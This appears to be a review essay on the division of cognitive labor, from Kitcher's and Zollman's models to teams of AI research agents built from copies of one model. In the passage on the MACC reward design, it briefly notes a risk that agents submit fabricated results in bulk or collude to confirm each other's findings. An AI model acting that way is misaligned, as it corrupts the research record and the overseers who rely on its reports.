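# Division of cognitive labor and premature consensus in populations of AI researchers

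## Research communities, consensus and copies of one model

The division of cognitive labor is how members of a research community divide themselves among rival approaches to a problem. Chemists who want to find a molecule's structure, for example, may photograph it with X-rays or build models of it by guesswork. The profession can put everyone on the better method or keep a few people on the other. In 1977, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn asked what a community should do in such a case, and Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, treated the question mathematically. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since modeled how a community's conclusions depend on who hears from whom.

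The question now also arises for populations of AI researchers, in which many AI agents propose ideas, run experiments and read each other's results on a common problem. These agents are often copies, meaning they run on the same trained model. Copies start out much less varied than human scientists, who differ in schooling, temperament and ambition even before they read each other's work. Copies can also read a new result as soon as it appears.

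### Believing in an approach and working on it

In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory, according to which burning bodies give off a special substance. By 1804 Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on April 23, 1787 the evidence favored phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment of Lavoisier's at noon reversed those figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch theories as soon as they hear the result. Each chemist has behaved reasonably, but anyone in charge of the entire workforce would think this a poor use of it, since the evidence was nearly even both before and after the experiment.

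An obvious fix is to separate believing in an approach from pursuing it. Chemists could all think the same approach is the most likely to succeed and still divide their working time among several. Kitcher accepts this distinction but thinks it is not enough. A chemist who only wants to hold true beliefs herself has little reason to spend years on a theory she thinks is false. She has a reason once she considers her colleagues, because they are already working on the favored theory and her effort may add more elsewhere.

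To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten chemists using X-rays have a 60% chance of finding the molecule's structure within a year, and five have a 55% chance, because the last five mostly repeat what the first five do. Model building is the worse method, giving five chemists a 20% chance. If all ten use X-rays, the community has a 60% chance of success. If five use each method, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance is 1 − (0.45 × 0.80), or 64%. The split is better even if everyone knows that X-rays are the better method. This result depends on diminishing returns. If ten chemists using X-rays had a 70% chance, the community should assign all ten to X-rays.

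Communities also get variety from disagreement. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had what looked like rigorous proofs that no available force could move a continent, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit's choice was irrational given the evidence at the time. A population of copies of one model may not include a dissenter like du Toit.

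### Exploration, consensus and open questions

Suppose a laboratory has one catalyst that worked in six trials out of ten and another that nobody has tried. Using the familiar one again is exploitation, or acting on what is already known. Trying the new one is exploration, which may waste a day but produces information. Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes exploration as a kind of public good, because the person who tries the uncertain option risks a worse result while the whole group benefits from the information. Individuals left to themselves may therefore explore too little.

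Premature consensus is agreement on an approach before anyone has tested better alternatives enough to judge them fairly. If a new catalyst works eight times in ten, two trials will both fail one time in twenty-five. If a laboratory publishes two such failures and everyone drops the catalyst, nobody runs the further trials that could correct the mistake. More honesty or better statistics would not help here, because neither can replace the missing trials.

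A group can also agree on a conclusion that its members' combined evidence does not support. Zollman illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People draw three marbles each in private, then announce in turn which color they think is more common in the bag. Suppose the first person draws two reds and a blue, and announces red. The second draws two blues and a red, but infers from the announcement that the first saw at least two reds. Their combined draws must then be tied or mostly red, so the second person also announces red. A third and a fourth person with two blues each reason in much the same way. All four have announced red, although they have drawn seven blue marbles and five red ones between them. Each reasoned correctly from what they knew, but they heard only each other's conclusions and not the draws behind them. Showing each other their marbles would fix this problem,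 but sharing data would not help in the case of the abandoned catalyst, where everybody already sees all the data there are.

Transient diversity is variety of approaches that lasts long enough for a community to find out which is better, and then gives way to agreement. For example, half the laboratories might use one catalyst and half another for a hundred trials, compare results, and then all adopt the better one. The drawback is that half of them use the worse catalyst during the trials. Zollman stresses that whatever preserves diversity also delays consensus, and that some ways of preserving it tend to split a community into lasting camps. On easy problems, where one option is obviously better, the delay has very little benefit.

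Anyone can measure the yield of the catalysts, but open-ended inquiry has no fixed score for progress, and its questions may change along the way. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) gives an example from the study of how language models work inside. A complete list of the weights and computations in a model's circuit describes its operation exactly, but researchers value it far less than an insightful explanation of how the circuit does its job. Telling the two apart takes judgment. This complicates transient diversity considerably, because a community without a reliable score also has to argue about when the contest between approaches is over.

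### An automated research team in late 2026

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with access to tools, so that it can write code, see the results and decide what to do next. In a typical research team, several agents work in parallel, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where its experiments don't disturb the others. They post findings to a shared forum and upload their code to common storage. A scoring service on a separate machine stores the test answers where the agents can't access them and returns a score for each method they submit. The nine copies of the model Claude in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) worked this way.

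*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a team of five agents that all read the same literature survey, with a leaderboard that ranks every method so far. Each agent starts every round in a fresh session and relies on a file of notes to know what it has already tried. Anything another agent writes can become part of what it reads next.

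Some populations are far larger. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts how about ten thousand agents running one internal OpenAI model proved in 88 hours that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. In October, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a similar deployment on measurements from millions of brain cells.

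In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) distinguish three common ways to organize AI research agents. A pipeline takes one project through fixed stages. A planner is a supervising agent that tells the others what to do, so it has to know in advance which questions are worth pursuing. A swarm puts agents in a shared environment without rules, where they tend to duplicate effort and follow one another. Asaria and colleagues instead propose a population of about ten thousand agents, in which a few hundred lead investigators write proposals and compete for computing time.

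People still choose most of the research directions, at least at OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), but people set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. When people choose the problems, the agents mostly divide up ways of solving them. Asaria and colleagues' ten thousand agents had more say over what to study. A human gave them the broad aim of improving how language models are trained, and the agents chose the questions.

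### What copies share and where they can differ

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to text, so they also share the effects of whatever the training data contained or left out. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give the example of the search for solid battery electrolytes, where several laboratories may have screened a family of materials and dropped it without publishing the failure. A model trained on the published papers has no information about that failure, and neither do its copies. Later training, which rewards answers that human raters prefer, also pushes a model toward familiar ideas, and Bisht and colleagues expect such a model to favor well-known families of electrolyte over unusual chemistries. Adding critics that run on the same model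 may not help much because, on their account, these critics re-rank the ideas it produces without making the rare ones more frequent.

Copies of one model can still differ in their instructions, what they have read, and the random sampling of their output. A designer can assign otherwise identical agents different directions, so that one begins with the data and another with the training procedure. An agent that has spent two days on its own failed experiments has also read different text from the other agents. Finally, a language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two copies can answer the same question differently and then diverge further as each builds on its own answer.

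Sampling repeatedly from one model produces less variety than one might expect. If a model opens with the same favorite approach nine times in ten, about eight of nine copies with identical instructions will begin there, and there is a 39% chance that all nine will. An approach that the model proposes once in a hundred tries has less than a 9% chance of appearing among the nine. Among ten thousand copies it should appear about a hundred times, so a large population can recover rare ideas, provided that the agents who propose them stay with them after seeing what everyone else is doing. Adding more copies doesn't help with ideas that the model never proposes.

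A team can also mix models. Du and Chung's research environment, Station, ran three agents on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents paused at intervals to reassess their direction. The designers wanted these reassessments to give a second opinion independent of the agent's own model, but GPT-5.5 wrote them for all six agents. Asaria and colleagues doubt that mixing models adds much diversity, because they think agents start out alike even across model families.

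### Variety in approaches, in beliefs and in errors

Variety in approaches is the range of approaches that members of a community are working on. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tracked it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on Anthropic's team of agents. They sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of method and measured how evenly the agents were spread across them.

Variety in beliefs means that members differ about which direction is most promising. A group can easily lack this even when its members work on different things. Nine copies of one model might each be assigned a different direction, yet all name the same one if asked which was best. They would then be likely to drift toward it as soon as their instructions allowed. The reverse happens in human departments whose members constantly disagree about theory but all want to use the same instrument.

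Variety in errors means that members make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw in a proof one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss it once in a thousand proofs. If they learned from the same faulty textbook and miss it in the same proofs, all three miss it one time in ten, and the second and third reviews add nothing. Such errors are called correlated. Nine agents on nine different approaches can still have correlated errors, for instance if they all misread the same test data. This problem is pressing because agents now produce results faster than people can check them. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that reviewing a few weeks' output from their own swarms would take them months, and their procedure has a fresh agent review every result. If that reviewer runs on the same model as the agent that produced the result, its approval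 is weaker evidence than an independent reviewer's would be.

### Why a population converges

Copies of one model may agree before they have learned anything about a problem, because they share the same starting inclinations. If nine copies work on the same problem without communicating, most may begin with the same approach. How they work after that can keep them from leaving it. Ha (2026) complains in *The Agentic Scientist* that fully autonomous research agents have a narrow range of ideas and improve them by short-sighted steps, each of which has to raise the score immediately. The natural remedy is to use different models or to assign the copies different directions.

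Sharing results leads agents to converge on one approach, even when they start with very different ones. An agent that reads of a colleague's better score has good reason to switch, but if every agent switches, the other approaches stop producing evidence. In some models, a community that shares fewer results is more likely to reach the truth, a finding philosophers call the Zollman effect. But sharing can also reduce duplicated work, which is why Chen and colleagues gave their agents a forum to help them build on one another's code. Asaria and colleagues seek a compromise with periodic conferences, which leave time to test divergent approaches before everyone sees which is ahead.

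Agents that have no contact with each other can still converge if they share a measure of success. This does no harm if the measure captures what people want, but often it captures only the part that is easy to compute. In the battery example, a search that maximizes how well a material conducts ions will not account for whether a factory could make it. Removing the measure does not necessarily widen the search. Du and Chung warn of a streetlight effect, in which agents without a clear measure choose questions that are easy to investigate and then persuade themselves that these are the important ones.

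These causes call for different remedies. Assigning directions changes where agents begin, but a busy forum can undo the effect within days. Removing the forum does not change inclinations that all the agents had from the start. Observation alone can seldom separate the causes, because they usually operate together. For example, Anthropic's nine copies, which quickly settled on similar ideas when they had no separate starting points, also shared a forum and a score. The evidence from models, human groups and automated teams therefore needs to show when a population of copies that read each other's results loses the variety of approaches that open-ended inquiry needs, which of these causes is responsible, and how to maintain that variety for long enough without preventing agreement altogether.

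## Models of how many researchers should work on each approach

In Kitcher's model, the chemists looking for a molecule's structure agree that X-rays are more likely to work than building models, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model building could have revealed it.

To work out how many of them should have built models, Kitcher gives each method a success function, the chance that the method delivers the answer if n people work on it. The function is zero when nobody works on the method and rises with each extra person. It levels off at a ceiling that depends on the method, because a method that doesn't suit the molecule won't work however many people use it. In the simplest version the chance is p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the ceiling and k sets how quickly the chance approaches it as people are added, so the first few people add the most. Kitcher also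 assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

### Twenty chemists and two methods

Suppose twenty chemists can use either X-rays or model building, and exactly one of these methods can work. The probability is 0.7 that it is X-rays and 0.3 that it is model building. If n chemists use the right method, they succeed with probability 1 − e^(−0.2n), which is 18% for one chemist, 63% for five and 86% for ten.

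If all twenty use X-rays, the community succeeds with probability 0.7 × (1 − e^(−4)), or 0.69. Almost all the remaining risk is that X-rays are the wrong method, and extra X-ray chemists can't reduce that risk. If twelve use X-rays and eight build models, the probability is (0.7 × 0.909) + (0.3 × 0.798), or 0.88. This is the best split, and moving one chemist either way lowers the probability slightly.

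Kitcher's general formula for the best number on the likelier method is n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k, where N is the size of the community and p₁ and p₂ are the two ceilings. Here it gives 12.1. The likelier method should have ln(p₁/p₂)/k more people than its rival, about four here, however large the community is. So five chemists should all use X-rays, while a hundred should divide almost evenly, 52 to 48. Large communities therefore lose more when everyone chooses the same method. A hundred chemists who divide this way are almost certain to succeed, but a hundred who all use X-rays still have only a 70% chance.

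Chemists who each want to be in the group that finds the answer won't arrive at this split. One who knows nothing about her colleagues compares a lone chemist's chances with each method and picks X-rays. One who finds the community already at 12–8 compares each group's chance of success if she joined it, 0.65 against 0.25, and also picks X-rays. She would choose differently if she asked how much she would add to the community's chance of success. Kitcher accepts that someone could call choosing that way individual rationality, but he thinks it is an altruistic ideal, rather different from what philosophers usually mean by rationality. A forum essay, *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, replies that even someone who cares only about truth might prefer a neglected method, because it leaves more unknown truths to find.

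Choosing between theories is riskier than choosing between methods, because a community that develops a false theory may waste all its effort. Kitcher assigns the value u₁ to the whole community working on the true theory, and −u₁ to the whole community working on the false one. If the community divides, and one theory overcomes its problems while the other fails to, the result is worth a smaller amount, u₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true, and p the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it. Dividing is better if p × u₂ exceeds (q₁ − q₂) × u₁. The case for working on a rival theory therefore weakens quickly as the evidence against it grows. If u₂ is half of u₁, p must be above 4% when the evidence is at 0.51 to 0.49, as in the phlogiston story, and above 80% when it is at 0.7 to 0.3.

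### Competition for credit

Kitcher next imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize, so each person's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. With all twenty on X-rays, each has a 3.4% chance. A chemist who leaves to build models alone has a 5.4% chance, so chemists switch until 16 are using X-rays and four are building models. Each X-ray chemist then has a 4.2% chance and each model builder has 4.1%, and anyone who switched would do worse. The community's chance of success is now 0.84, which recovers about four-fifths of what the truth-seekers lost.

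Credit-seekers stop short of the best split because a newcomer to a crowded method takes a share of the credit for what her colleagues would have achieved without her. The sixteenth X-ray chemist adds only 0.006 to the community's chance of success, but would add 0.024 by building models instead. Kitcher's shortcut, that credit-seekers divide in proportion to the methods' ceilings, holds only if each method attracts enough people to come close to its ceiling. Model building doesn't attract enough here, so the shortcut's 14–6 split doesn't apply.

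Some methods achieve almost nothing until several people work on them. Kitcher models such a method's chance of success with an S-shaped curve, p × (3n² − 2n³/m)/m², where n is the number of people working on the method and m is the number who can usefully do so. Suppose m is five and all twenty chemists use X-rays. A chemist who switches alone has a 3.1% chance of the prize, against 3.5% if she stays, so nobody switches. Two who switch together have a 5.3% chance each, and others then follow until the split is 14–6 and both methods have as many people as they can use. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can move a whole group of students at once may make a community more flexible.

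In practice, scientists rarely share credit equally. Under the priority rule, the first to make a discovery gets all the credit, however close the others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) explains the rule as a way to allocate effort among research programs, and argues that it suits cases where a second success adds little to the first.

The example of the twenty chemists can't illustrate this because only one of their methods can succeed. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, restate Strevens's model with a hundred researchers and two programs that might both succeed. With n people, the better program succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) and the worse one with probability n/(n + 50), so the best split is 70 researchers in the better program and 30 in the worse. If society rewarded every success, and researchers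 earned credit for what they added to their own program's chance, about 39 would join the better program and 61 the worse, because they would be rewarded even when their success duplicated the other program's.

The priority rule gives no credit for a duplicate result that comes second, which draws researchers back to the better program. How far it draws them depends on which program would finish first when both succeed. If each is equally likely to finish first, the split only moves to about 43–57. If the better program always finishes first, the split overshoots to 82–18. The rule produces the best split if the better program would finish first about nine times in ten. So the rule works well in this example only if the more promising program is usually also the faster one.

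### Objections to the credit models

The chemists in this model know each project's success function and how many colleagues work on it. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that real scientists know neither. They also doubt that a project has an objective chance of success between zero and one. Phlogiston chemists had no chance of finding the real principles of chemistry, so on this view a success function can only describe how people would bet, and different people would bet differently. Kitcher replies that scientists do have a rough sense of when a method is overcrowded, and that the probabilities idealize that sense.

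Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 researchers who chose in turn between an easy project and a hard one of equal value, each earning credit for what they added. When the researchers could see everyone's choices, most took the hard project, which was the right allocation. When they could see only part of the community, most took the easy one, and when they could see very little of it, all of them did. Giving them different beliefs about how easy the projects were did less harm, misallocating between 1% and 12% of them. This suggests that, at least in this model, knowing where everyone is working matters more than agreeing on how easy the projects are. Muldoon and Weisberg favor models in which researchers learn how good an approach is only as results come in.

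Credit can also draw too many researchers to some programs and too few to others. In Rubin and Schneider's simulations, news of a discovery travels through personal contacts, so when two people make the same discovery, the better-connected one tends to get the prestige. When a community started at the best split between programs and newcomers considered how often people from their own social group had recently won credit in each, the community soon drifted away from that split. In the model in *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2020), competition lowers the quality of the work. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, who rush for fear that someone else will publish first, so the most important projects are done worst.

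Kleinberg and Oren show in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* that distorting credit can sometimes help. For the twenty chemists, an 80% larger prize for succeeding by model building would move the credit-seekers from a 16–4 split to the best split of 12–8. But whoever sets the bonus needs to know the success functions, and someone who knew them could just tell people which approach to work on.

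Strevens's argument depends on the first discovery being correct. If it is wrong, a second team's work would add a lot. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, doubts that this condition holds in much experimental science. A large project in psychology replicated only about 39% of published findings, and the company Amgen replicated 11% of 53 landmark papers in cancer research. Other scientists had cited the findings that failed to replicate about as often as those that replicated. Under the priority rule, researchers get credit when they publish and have little to gain from checking anyone else's result.

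Kitcher remarks that even fraud may help a community divide its labor, but he says little about its costs. The forum essay suggests that glory-seekers would avoid fraud because exposure ruins careers, but this deterrent is weak if hardly anyone repeats experiments. The essay also cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, who argues that truth-seekers may commit more fraud than credit-seekers. For instance, someone certain that a theory is right might fake a result to convince everyone else. If so, fraud is a problem for any community that doesn't check its results, whatever motivates its members.

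### Twenty copies of one model

If twenty copies of one AI model replace the chemists, they all correctly say that X-rays are the method more likely to work. If each copy then works on the method it thinks more likely to work, all twenty use X-rays, and the team's chance of success is 0.69.

However, copies with identical judgment can still do different work. If every copy is told to draw a random number and use X-rays with probability 0.6, the copies spread out across the two methods, and their chance of success averages 0.86. If a coordinator assigns twelve to X-rays and eight to models, the chance is 0.88. Numbering the copies and telling the first twelve to use X-rays would produce the same split without discussion.

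| How the twenty choose | X-rays–models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All pick the likelier method | 20–0 | 0.69 |
| Each picks X-rays with probability 0.9 | 18–2 on average | 0.77 |
| Equal shares of credit | 16–4 | 0.84 |
| Each picks X-rays with probability 0.6 | 12–8 on average | 0.86 |
| A coordinator halves the team | 10–10 | 0.86 |
| A coordinator uses the best split | 12–8 | 0.88 |

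The randomness has to be deliberate, because a model whose sampled answers favor X-rays nine times in ten would leave the team with a 0.77 chance of success. With a hundred copies, the 0.6 rule makes success almost certain, so a coordinator could add almost nothing. If all hundred copies choose the same approach, their chance of success is still only 0.70.

Telling each copy to work wherever it adds most, which is the altruism that Kitcher thought too much to expect of people, leads to the 12–8 split if the copies choose one at a time and can see the earlier choices. It can fail if they choose simultaneously. Suppose all twenty are on X-rays and reconsider at the same moment. Each copy correctly calculates that its leaving would lower the team's chance of success by 0.003 and that the first model builder would raise it by 0.054. All twenty switch to model building, and that chance falls to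 0.29. Human scientists would probably hear the news at different times and respond to it differently, but copies that read the same forum could easily all move at once.

### Rewards for agents without careers

An agent has no career to advance and no use for a prize. A designer might have it compete on a leaderboard instead, but a leaderboard that shows only scores lacks the incentive that spread the chemists across methods. The chemists left X-rays because each extra colleague using them reduced everyone's share of the prize, whereas an agent's score on such a leaderboard doesn't depend on how many other agents use its method.

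In *MACC*, Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026) propose rewards for AI agents that belong to different organizations and work on the same data. A shared board would show what each agent has tried, including intermediate results, so that others can avoid repeating it by accident. If one agent deliberately reproduced another's result, both would get a reward. This would reward the checking that Romero says the priority rule discourages. Oyama and colleagues warn that the incentive might also lead agents to submit fabricated results in bulk or collude to confirm each other's. They have not yet tested the design.

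Asaria and colleagues reward labs with computing time, granted before the work starts. A human issues a call with a budget. Each lead investigator in the invited labs either writes a proposal or explains why they are declining. Three AI judges score the proposals for method, value and boldness, and the highest-scoring proposals get grants. A lab that tests a claim keeps its grant whether or not the claim holds up, so it has less reason to hide a negative result. When they asked one group for proofs, checkable by hand, of tighter bounds on a famous number in combinatorics, the group found none and reported where each technique failed.

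Grants may not spread agents out, though. Each judge scores each proposal independently, so a proposal doesn't lose points for resembling others. Agents can also write proposals with very little effort, and one small call attracted nearly a hundred. Asaria and colleagues' population first worked on improving how language models are trained, and the labs converged on one technique, growing a large model from a smaller trained one. The human in charge wrote each later call in response to the labs' papers, so the calls narrowed too. Labs could still dissent within the topic. One that had taken no part in the early work proposed to redo the comparison with stricter accounting, and it reported that growing a model needs about 30% less computing for the same quality. Other labs tested the claim and did not all agree.

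### What a coordinator must know

Asaria and colleagues doubt that a planner can pick the right questions in advance, and they suspect that one would have missed the accounting problem. They have not yet tested this by running a planner on the same budget.

The example of the twenty chemists suggests that a coordinator can sometimes manage with very little knowledge. A coordinator who doesn't know which method is better and splits the team in half reaches 0.86. Even one who gets the odds backwards and assigns eight chemists to X-rays and twelve to models reaches 0.83, compared with the 0.69 the team would get by acting on its correct shared opinion.

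This tolerance for error depends on there being only two methods. Suppose that nine alternatives to X-rays, instead of one, share the remaining 0.3 equally. A coordinator who puts two copies on each of the ten methods gets 0.33. Even the best allocation gets only about 0.70, barely more than putting everyone on X-rays. With many long shots, a coordinator has to know which ones deserve staff, and diversity for its own sake can do serious harm. The coordinator also needs to know how many agents a method requires before it produces anything. Teams with assigned directions face the further practical difficulty of keeping agents on their assigned method when another one looks better.

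Kitcher and Strevens both take the rival approaches as given, so their models don't help if the right approach isn't among them. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) points out that inventing a new approach takes the same labor as developing an old one. In its model, a theory becomes more attractive as more people work on it at once and less attractive as past contributions accumulate. Researchers gather around a theory, solve its easier problems and then leave to start new theories.

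A coordinator should also revise the odds as results come in. If twelve copies use X-rays, eight build models and neither group finds the structure, the probability that X-rays are the right method falls from 0.70 to 0.51.

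## Models of researchers who share their results

Kitcher's chemists know from the start how promising each method is, but real researchers have to find out by experiment, and an experiment usually gives evidence only about the method they used. Each result therefore affects both what a community believes and what it tests next, which is how two unlucky trials could end all work on the better catalyst.

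Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), imagines four medical researchers who can use an established treatment or a new one. A, B, C and D think the new treatment is better with probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so C and D try it while A and B stay with the old one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both experiments happen to come out slightly against it, which occurs 16% of the time. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two-thirds. Once all four have heard both results, even D puts the probability at only 0.46, and nobody tries the new treatment again. If D had heard only her own result, she would still have put the probability at 0.56 and run a second experiment.

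### A bandit problem with colleagues

A gambler who faces two slot machines with unknown payout rates learns about a machine only by playing it. Statisticians call this a bandit problem. In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modeled groups of people who face the same bandit problem and see some of each other's results. Zollman later adapted their model to science.

In his simulations, everyone knows that the old method succeeds in 50% of trials. The new one succeeds in either 50.1% or 49.9%, and the researchers don't know which. Each starts with a random belief, anywhere between 0 and 1, about how probable it is that the new method is better. In every round, those above 0.5 use the new method and the rest use the old one, for 1,000 trials each. They then look at their own results and those of their neighbors in the communication network, and revise their beliefs by Bayes's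 rule:

new odds = old odds × (0.501/0.499)^(successes − failures)

Only trials of the new method are evidence about which method is better, because the old method would produce the same results either way. Suppose a researcher who puts the probability that the new method is better at 0.51 tries it and sees 480 successes and 520 failures. Her probability falls to 0.47, and she goes back to the old method. Even when the new method is better, about one experiment in ten of this size turns out at least that badly.

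The researchers in these models are short-sighted in that they never use a method they think is inferior just to learn about it. One defense of this assumption is that careers reward current success. The researchers also take their colleagues' data at face value and infer nothing from a colleague's choice of method.

Let x be the share of researchers using the new method in a given round. Diversity can be measured by x(1 − x), which is largest when the community divides evenly and zero when everyone agrees. If x reaches 0, it stays there, because trials of the old method carry no information about the new one. A community at x = 1 can still discover a mistake, because it keeps producing results about the new method. Diversity is transient in the useful sense if x(1 − x) stays above zero until the evidence is strong, and then falls to zero with x at 1. A community can therefore fail by reaching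 x = 0 too early or by staying divided.

### Complete networks, wheels and cycles

Zollman first compared three networks. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring, and each sees only the results of the two people next to her. A wheel is a cycle in which one member exchanges results with everyone. He ran 10,000 simulations of each network in which the new method was in fact better. He stopped each run when everyone had gone back to the old method or when everyone was more than 99.99% sure that the new one was better.

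The cycle was the most reliable network at every size he tried, and the complete network was the least reliable. With ten researchers, the community finds the better method about 97% of the time in a cycle and 89% of the time in a complete network. But the complete network is much faster, and adding members speeds it up further because everyone gets more data per round. A larger cycle takes longer because information has farther to travel.

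Zollman then simulated every possible network of three to six people. The best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and sparser networks did better. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the community in two. The five fastest were missing at most three of the possible links.

The sparse networks did better because a run of bad results reached fewer people. After a disappointing round, about four times as many researchers changed methods in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it a round later. Good results also spread slowly in a sparse network, so Zollman presents the finding as a trade-off between reliability and speed. If the old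 method is better, researchers in every connected network end up using it, and sharing less only delays this.

### Stubborn researchers

In a second version of the model, from 2010, the researchers are uncertain about the success rates of both methods and consider every possible rate. A researcher's initial belief about a method works like a record of α successes and β failures in imaginary trials, and she adds the results of real trials to it. After s successes in n real trials, she expects a success rate of (α + s)/(α + β + n). In the basic simulations, α and β were random numbers between 0 and 4, so a single experiment of 1,000 trials far outweighed the initial belief.

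Suppose instead that two researchers both expect the new method to succeed 52% of the time, but the first holds this belief as if it came from four trials and the second as if it came from 4,000. Both then see 470 successes in 1,000 real trials. The first now expects 47% and goes back to the old method, while the second expects 51% and continues testing the new one. Strong initial beliefs can therefore preserve diversity even if everyone sees all the results.

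In simulations with seven researchers, raising the upper limit on α and β into the thousands reversed the ranking of the networks. The complete network became the best because stubborn researchers didn't abandon a method after one bad round, and they shared enough data to be persuaded eventually. The cycle became the worst because its equally stubborn members each saw only their own results and those of two others. Some of these communities were still divided after 10,000 rounds. At a limit of about 3,000, the three networks did equally well, though slightly worse than a cycle of open-minded researchers or a complete network of very stubborn ones. Combining limited communication with stubbornness is worse than using either alone. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that agreeing too slowly on a successful theory does harm.

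### Where the effect disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings. It measured the Zollman effect as the cycle's advantage over the complete network, and found that the effect exists only when learning is hard, which requires the two methods to be very similar, the community to be small and the experiments to be small.

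For ten researchers running 1,000 trials each, the advantage was below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage grew when experiments were smaller, because short runs of data mislead more often, and shrank when communities were larger. With 100 researchers and the original success rate of 50.1%, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and needed 20 rounds on average. The cycle found it in every run but needed 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as many, for a gain of less than one percentage point.

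Rosenstock and colleagues also examined a variant by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the method they think is worse. The cycle did better when they did this 5% of the time, but the complete network did better when they did it 35% of the time. At the higher rate, some researchers were always testing each method, so sharing results carried little danger. Both differences shrank as the better method became easier to recognize.

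A draft by Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". The published paper says only that the findings should reduce confidence that the effect is common in real communities, because nobody knows which settings describe those communities. It still argues that there are better ways to handle hard problems than ignoring good data. Researchers could keep investigating both theories when one looks worse, or agree in advance on how much data they need before accepting or rejecting a theory.

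This seems right as general advice, though hard cases may not be rare in automated research. If two training methods differ by a fraction of a percentage point and each agent compares them in a handful of runs, the problem is hard enough for the effect to appear in a small team.

### Larger groups

Rosenstock and colleagues compared the sparsest and densest networks in the range, a cycle and a complete network. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, tested the densities in between. They simulated 3 to 96 agents choosing between methods that succeed 50% and 49% of the time, with one trial per agent per round. After 2,000 rounds, sparser networks did better only in groups of up to eight. In groups of 12 or more, the best density was about 35%. After 10,000 rounds it was closer to 20%, because slow networks had had time to catch up.

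Networks with the same average success can differ in how much their results vary between runs. In groups of 48, the sparsest network and one with 78% of possible links both averaged about 80% of agents on the better method after 2,000 rounds. Most runs on the sparse network ended near that proportion, whereas on the dense network all agents used the better method in about three-quarters of runs and none did in the rest. Jonard and colleagues call the dense network riskier. A designer who plans to combine the agents' findings at the end should probably prefer the sparse network, because some of its agents will nearly always be using the better method.

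They then divided 96 agents into tightly linked groups and redirected some of the links at random, mostly to agents in other groups. Groups of 12 to 24 with about 10% of links redirected did best. Each group settled quickly on a method, sometimes the wrong one, and the few outside links let groups that had chosen well correct the others. This design is probably more practical than a ring for a large population of AI agents, because it keeps most of the benefit of working together.

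### Data, averages and verdicts

Researchers in the bandit model share raw data, but in other models they share opinions, and more communication can then have quite different effects. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) compares three kinds of sharing under identical conditions. Ten agents each collected one piece of evidence about a true hypothesis per round for 100 rounds. In the first version, they shared the evidence itself. In the second, each agent averaged its belief with its neighbors' beliefs. In the third, they announced only whether they thought the hypothesis was true, and listeners treated each announcement as a new piece of evidence.

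When the agents interpreted evidence correctly, sharing it worked best, followed by averaging, and both beat no communication. Announcing verdicts generally did worse than no communication. An agent repeats its verdict every round even if it has learned little since the last one, so its neighbors count the same few observations repeatedly. Many of these groups became unanimously certain, sometimes of the wrong answer. Averaging has a milder form of the same problem. Zollman notes that people who repeatedly average their opinions count some information twice, and that the opinions of people with many connections get too much weight.

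Sharing data never produces a Zollman effect in Assaad's model because the agents keep receiving evidence whatever they believe, so an unlucky start only delays them. The effect arises in the bandit model because agents both share data and freely choose what to test. Anyone running a team of AI agents could therefore let them share everything but control which experiments they run.

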